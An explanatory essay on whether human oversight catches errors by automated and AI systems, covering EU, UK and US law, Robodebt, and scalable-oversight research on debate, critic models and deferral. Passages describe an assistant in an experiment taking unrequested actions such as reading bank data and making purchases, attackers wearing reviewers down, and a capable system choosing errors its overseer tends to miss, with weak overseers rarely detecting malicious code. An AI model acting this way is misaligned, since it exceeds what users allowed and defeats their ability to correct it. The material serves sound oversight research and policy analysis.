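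People may miss an agent's mistake even when they read its request carefully, because the request often shows a command without its effects. A user who approves running a script also approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

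Plain descriptions don't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a short simulated day, in which it tried to take 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Others first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. They saw fewer requests but were no stricter. Some people may have wanted the actions they approved, since a traveller might be glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight.

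*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's proposal to send people only uncertain or high-impact actions. Like other forms of deferral, this depends on how well the system recognises those actions. The same document describes a threat distinct from ordinary carelessness, in which attackers deliberately wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

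People push back more often when an agent asks them to approve a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. They may reject many plans because of taste rather than safety, but a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. Approving a sound plan doesn't protect the user from a command that departs from it. The automated check was much better than the testers at stopping dangerous commands.

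## What do laws ask of human oversight, and does it deliver?

Many laws rely on people to catch the errors of automated systems, although experiments suggest that people often miss them. Some require a person to oversee the system. Others regulate a decision more strictly if no person took a real part in it, which gives organisations a reason to involve one.

### The overseer in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires an overseer. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit assessment, hiring and law enforcement, and its Article 14 covers how people must be able to oversee these systems. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to:

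- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decline to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article lists abilities but sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A bank might provide all five to an officer who still misses nine errors in ten, although a court could decide that this was not the "effective" oversight the article requires. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

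When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. If each checker wrongly accepts one in five false matches, both will accept only one in 25 when their errors are independent, but still one in five when the second simply follows the first.

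A wrongful arrest in Detroit in 2020 shows how little a second check can add. Software had matched a blurry video of a shoplifter to Robert Williams's driving licence photo. The report carried a warning that the match was not grounds for arrest, so police showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked Williams. But she had seen only the same video, not the theft itself. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

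Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as lending and hiring, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

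### Who has decided if the officer always follows the score?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

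A bank could try to escape this rule by having an officer sign every refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

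Article 22 applies only to decisions that are made by automated processing alone and have a significant effect. The CJEU (2023) held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score also had a significant effect, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low. Since the score played a "determining role" in what the bank did, it was itself the decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation of the refusal because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not have given a proper one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

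On this reasoning, a person's signature doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one, because the test is how much the score settles in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave, so the same score might be a decision at one bank and only advice at another. The judgment sets no percentage at which advice becomes a decision.

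A bank officer who almost always agrees with an automated score may be following it, or she may be reading the files and reaching the same answer. Suppose she refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. The bank could find out why by giving her 100 similar applications with the scores hidden. If she refuses 95, she probably made most of the earlier decisions herself, but if she refuses only 60, the score probably determined nearly 40 of her earlier refusals.

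### Rules that turn on "meaningful" involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A bank may let a program refuse the baker if the bank tells her about the decision and lets her respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

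The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have intervened in 10,000 decisions but never did, none of those decisions would count as entirely automated.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets a much higher bar for everyone else in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In every case, before the decision takes effect, a person must understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. Under deferral, the cases that the machine settles alone would therefore count as solely automated, even if people handle the rest carefully.

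US rules are moving in the same direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard policymakers are turning to by default. From 1 January 2027, rules adopted by California's privacy regulator will apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. These businesses must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

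### Oversight in use

Organisations may think they have human involvement when they do not. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 UK employers and concludes that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some may have wrongly classed their tools as decision support, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. The employers had volunteered, and more careless ones may have stayed away.

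In one of the ICO's examples, a company uses an automated assessment to handle about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If one person spent five minutes reviewing each application, the work would take about 22 weeks. The ICO found that efficiency and real review conflicted most when the employers it spoke to were rejecting applicants.

Even where people make each decision, they may not correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a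 loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how the applicants they chose had done.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

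The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men when other characteristics were the same. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people ignored much of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. But advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets the job.

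The experiment suggests that knowing about discrimination is not enough to make overseers prevent it. It is weaker evidence on whether they would notice discrimination themselves, since the researchers told them about it. The pay gave people a reason to pick whoever would perform best, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two on the applicants' data. In later interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

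### The case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He finds three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that people can overrule the machine at their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Washington State's law on facial recognition, in force since 2021, takes the last approach. When an agency uses the technology for significant decisions, trained people with the authority to change those decisions must be able to review them.

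Green questions the assumption behind all three approaches, that a person can recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Research suggests that people mostly cannot. They accept bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make matters worse, as many bail judges and hiring managers did. Green argues that requiring human oversight therefore gives little protection but makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

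The first half of this argument is well supported as a claim about what usually happens. In one exception, call workers in Allegheny County reduced a racial gap that their risk score would have produced. The second half is harder to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person nearest an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest the system similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

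In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. The safety operator, who was alone in the car, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had also asked her to spend long periods watching a system that seldom needed intervention, which people do badly.

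Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Walter (2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm.

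### What else oversight is for

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, argues that human oversight, besides catching errors, serves accountability and empathy. Both are part of the argument from legitimacy. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

These are good reasons to involve people, but not all of them require a person to approve every decision. An appeal needs somebody who can reopen a case after a refusal. Accountability needs a named person who chose the system and can change it, and the officer who signs the letters usually can't change it. An organisation can learn from overrides only if somebody records and analyses them.

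Appeals also correct only the errors that people contest. If a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants and ten of them appeal, a perfect appeals officer still leaves 90 errors uncorrected. The people hurt most by these errors may be the least likely to appeal, because they lack the time, documents or confidence to challenge a bank.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of a government removing individual checks and ignoring institutional ones. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023.

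Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The welfare department had long compared the income people reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two differed, staff investigated and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme made the recipient explain the difference instead. If she did not reply or could not supply the details, the department divided her annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

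Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation used that average as her income for every fortnight in which she claimed benefits, so she appeared to owe money.

In December 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless treated a change in the law as unnecessary. An online system automated much of the process in 2016, and the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

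Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that it was raising debts people did not owe. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated that year, but the commission found that officials misled the investigation. Also in 2017, a tribunal member began ruling that such debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and affected only the people who brought the cases.

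The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

A reviewer with the time and power to obtain payslips would have prevented many of the false debts, all of which would have passed a check that only confirmed the department had averaged correctly. Robodebt supports Green's view that the most important check comes before a system starts. It also reveals a weakness in his proposal, because an agency that hides legal advice from ministers could hide it from the public too.

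The staff nearest the system took much of the public's anger, but the commission could compel witnesses and documents, and it traced responsibility to senior officials and ministers. The blame therefore reached further than Elish's idea might suggest.

### Reviewing cases or reviewing the system

Some faults are almost invisible in single cases. Suppose a bank's program misreads the income of 4% of self-employed applicants and 2% of employees. An officer who reviews 40 files a day, half from each group, and catches every error would find about four a week among the self-employed and two among employees. She could easily put the difference down to chance. An auditor who checked 5,000 files from each group would find about 200 and 100, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

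An auditor could not tell from loan statistics that a particular baker has a new supply contract, or how refused borrowers would have repaid. Individual review works best for facts specific to one person, while oversight of the whole system works best for faults that affect many. The AI Act provides for some of both, since Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to monitor it and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

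Either kind of overseer needs information, time, competence, authority and an incentive to act:

| | Officer reviewing one loan | Team overseeing the program |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The file, the main reasons for the score, and facts the program lacked | Error rates, overrides and outcomes by group, and access to test the program |
| Time | Enough to read the file before the decision takes effect | Regular audits, with another before any major change |
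| Competence | Knows lending and where the program tends to fail | Knows statistics, lending and the law |
| Authority | Can change the decision without asking permission | Can suspend the program and reopen past decisions |
| Incentive | Managers don't penalise her for justified overrides or slower work | Its budget and careers don't depend on the program's success |

Laws can require training and grant authority fairly easily. Securing enough time for oversight is harder, because it reduces the savings that led the organisation to automate, and securing the right incentives may be harder still. Taylor knew enough to see that Robodebt was wrong but had no power to stop it. The ministers and senior officials who had that power had already counted the expected savings in the government's budget.

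## How can people judge the work of a system more capable than they are?

An overseer with enough time and authority can still fail if she has to judge work that she could not have done herself. People often manage to do this. A patient who knows nothing about surgery, for example, can tell whether his knee bends after an operation. An overseer's ability to do the same with a machine's work depends first on whether the work is easier to check than to do.

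### When checking is easier than doing

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the cost of every possible cable. Computer scientists call the cheapest network that reaches every town a minimum spanning tree. To check a proposed network, take each cable it leaves out and find the network's route between the same two towns. If the omitted cable costs less than the most expensive cable on that route, swapping them saves money. If no swap saves money, the network is the cheapest possible.

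Since the 1990s, computer scientists have known how to make this check in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of possible cables. Finding the cheapest network that fast was harder. The known methods either made random choices or came with a slightly weaker guarantee. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time method that makes no random choices. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

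The three needed to know that the method works on every network and is always fast enough, which takes a proof. A reader who knows the field well enough to follow each step can check a proof she could not have invented. Simplifying the argument also tests it, because somebody who can restate it more simply has probably understood it. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related problem about spanning trees, describes a similar division of work, in which Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm and the researchers replaced parts of it with simpler ones and verified the result.

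A proof-checking program can even do the verifying. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Geek News Central's *The Unreadable Proof #1888* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code. At one line per second, reading it would take more than two years of full-time work. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, although no person could yet read it.

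They also certified the statement of the theorem. Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so somebody has to confirm that the formal version means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That takes much less work than reading the proof, and about the same amount however clever the proof is.

Mathematicians want to understand why a proof works as well as know that it is correct. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, describes how Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. The proof checker Lean had already certified it, but they wanted to understand why it worked. Only some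 of the released results had Lean certificates, and OpenAI had to retract a claim about another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

Programs are somewhat harder to judge than formal proofs. A manager who can't write code can run a new payroll program on last year's hours and compare the results with what people were paid. But this tests only the cases in last year's records, so the program might pass and still underpay anyone who works on 29 February.

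Nobody can test a long-range plan this way before adopting it. If a system proposes a 20-year plan for a city's water supply, an engineer can check its costs and rainfall figures today, but not whether demand will grow as the plan assumes. Nobody will ever see how the rejected plans would have turned out. Research directions raise the same problem, which is why tests of models' research judgement have had to rely on experts' opinions. Dwarkesh gives an extreme example in *Michael Nielsen*. Ancient Athenians rejected Aristarchus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because the stars would then appear to shift during the year, and they saw no shift. The test was sound, but nobody could measure the shift until 1838.

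### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In experiments, researchers must know the right answers to score the people judging the model's work, so they usually choose a task on which the model does better than those people but worse than experts, a design called sandwiching.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions outside their expertise and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. The participants could question a chatbot that often made mistakes. With its help, they did much better than people working alone and about ten percentage points better than the chatbot alone.

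The instructions suggested ways to get reliable information from the unreliable chatbot. Participants could ask it for a quotation and search the story to check that the quotation was real, or ask for the best arguments for and against each answer. They could also restart the conversation, because the chatbot tended to stay consistent with its first mistake. Searching for a quotation works for the same reason as checking a cable network, since finding one sentence is much easier than reading the whole story.

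That chatbot's mistakes were often easy to expose, and newer models argue better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure, falsehoods persuaded them as well as truths did. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. In the survey of initial opinions, people gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, which left only about one answer in nine both confident and correct.

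### Letting two models argue

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's errors, and a weaker judge decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let two models read a story that the judge could not see and argue over a question about it. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were real.

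| Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| A weaker model | 48% | 76% |

These are large gains, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. Someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it, but a judge who can't follow the mathematics may gain nothing from hearing two experts disagree about it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. Debate did better than consultancy, but they did not find a clear advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues conclude from several such studies that debate helps only when the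 debaters know something the judge does not.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. With an ordinary adviser that is right 95% of the time, the same judge would score 95%, and a debate could easily lower that by making the wrong answer sound reasonable. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore matters most where the system might mislead people on purpose.

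That danger is hard to rule out because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate has a reason to reveal that evidence.

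### Pointing out the faults

A critic model lists specific faults for a person to check, rather than arguing for an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code that other models had written. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

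The critics also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer false ones. The team showed no synergy in the number of bugs caught, though a company that loses time on every false report might still prefer it.

Checking a criticism can be easier than producing one. If a critic writes that a program fails when a list is empty, a contractor reviewing the program can run it with an empty list, without having to think of that case herself. If the critic misses a fault, she gets no such help, and may search less carefully because the critic found nothing.

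Overseers can also look for problems in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Splitting the fact-checking by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how people and AI could divide a job that people already find difficult, checking facts in a chatbot's answers. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each of which careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. They compared an AI fact-checker with 475 online workers screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

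The AI broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. People took over the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower. This handover, called deferral, worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were hard for the AI.

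| Who gives the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people taking the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people taking the 280 and seeing its evidence | 91.3% | about 85% |

The last figure follows from the others, assuming the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences stayed the same. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results, so the estimated gain from deferral is probably slightly too high. But a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

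To find out what to show people, the team tried ten versions of an assistant based on the same AI. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. On the sentences where the AI had low confidence, they did best when they saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected. This makes sense because the AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, but a page it had found could still contain the answer.

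*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern in a study by Xu and colleagues (2026). When people saw the model's answers, they relied on them too much for the low-confidence items where their own judgement was most useful.

As Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, the assistant's evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict began to make their judgements worse. If an organisation chooses an assistant based on one early test, that assistant could later make its reviewers' judgements worse.

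Deferral also doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 errors. The 280 sentences sent to people contained 111 of them. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences that nobody else checked. A better AI fact-checker would make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to find.

The study can't show what happens once the AI outperforms the best human raters, because it uses their labels as the correct answers. If the AI found a mistake that all of those raters had missed, its verdict would count as wrong. Sandwiching has the same limit, because it needs experts who are more capable than the model to supply the answers.

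### Does human judgement become noise?

Some researchers expect human judgement to remain useful as an independent check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a well-designed team should outperform either the person or the AI alone, because their strengths differ. It also warns that people might always accept a persuasive answer that an AI "spoon-fed" them, which could remove the benefit of involving them.

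The opposing view is that people's verdicts become uninformative as the gap in ability widens. The evidence includes pooled experiments in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. In chess, human-computer teams' lead over engines has shrunk, and in programming, people approved most of the dangerous commands that an agent proposed.

A person's judgement can be too unreliable to overrule a system but still help find its errors. For example, a loan officer might catch 70% of a program's errors and wrongly flag 5% of its correct decisions. If the program makes one error in 200 decisions, most of her flags are wrong, so the bank can't just reverse every decision she flags. But an expensive second check of the flagged decisions would find 70% of the errors for about a twentieth of the cost of checking everything.

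If a bank employee reviewing an automated system's decisions is as likely to flag a right decision as a wrong one, her verdicts don't help the bank find errors. The bank could do as well by picking decisions to check at random.

Several such officers can be much more useful than one if their errors are independent. In that case, if three of them flag the same decision, there is about a 93% chance that it is wrong. But a persuasive explanation that misled one of them would probably mislead the others too.

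The calculation also assumes that the system isn't trying to mislead its overseer. If it were, it could choose errors that she tends to miss, and she might catch far fewer than 70% of them. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this kind of contest using games between language models. They estimated that an overseer 400 Elo points weaker than the system would succeed about half the time in debate but only about 10% of the time in detecting malicious code, even with help from models of intermediate strength. The overseers were models rather than people, and the games were simple, but the results suggest that the type of task matters as much as the size of the gap in strength.

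On this evidence, human verdicts on individual answers become less valuable as systems improve. This happens soonest when people have only the system's own account to go on, and later when they can test a claim themselves, as with a quotation or an empty list. People hardly need to keep up with the system when it provides a formal proof.

People may also keep the role of setting goals. A system may know far more than the baker about loans, but she still decides whether she prefers lower payments or getting out of debt sooner. Similarly, an advisory group of mathematicians said in response to OpenAI's release that they must be able to formulate their own questions, rather than only study results that AI companies have chosen.

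*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), for example, began with its author's question about networks, his proof for a special case, and an idea for a new algorithm that came out of a conversation with a colleague. GPT-6 Astra extended the proof to the general case and worked on the algorithm, so the author did less of the proving himself. Claude Opus 5.5 then did most of the translation of the results into Lean, and Astra reviewed the code.

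People who set a goal for a system still have to judge whether the system has met it. A mathematician can state a theorem and use the program Lean to check the proof. A city council can state just as clearly that it wants clean, affordable water for 20 years, but it has no such program to check the plan. If the council can't assess the plan itself, it can ask for one that it can inspect and change along the way, such as building one reservoir and measuring demand before committing to the next.
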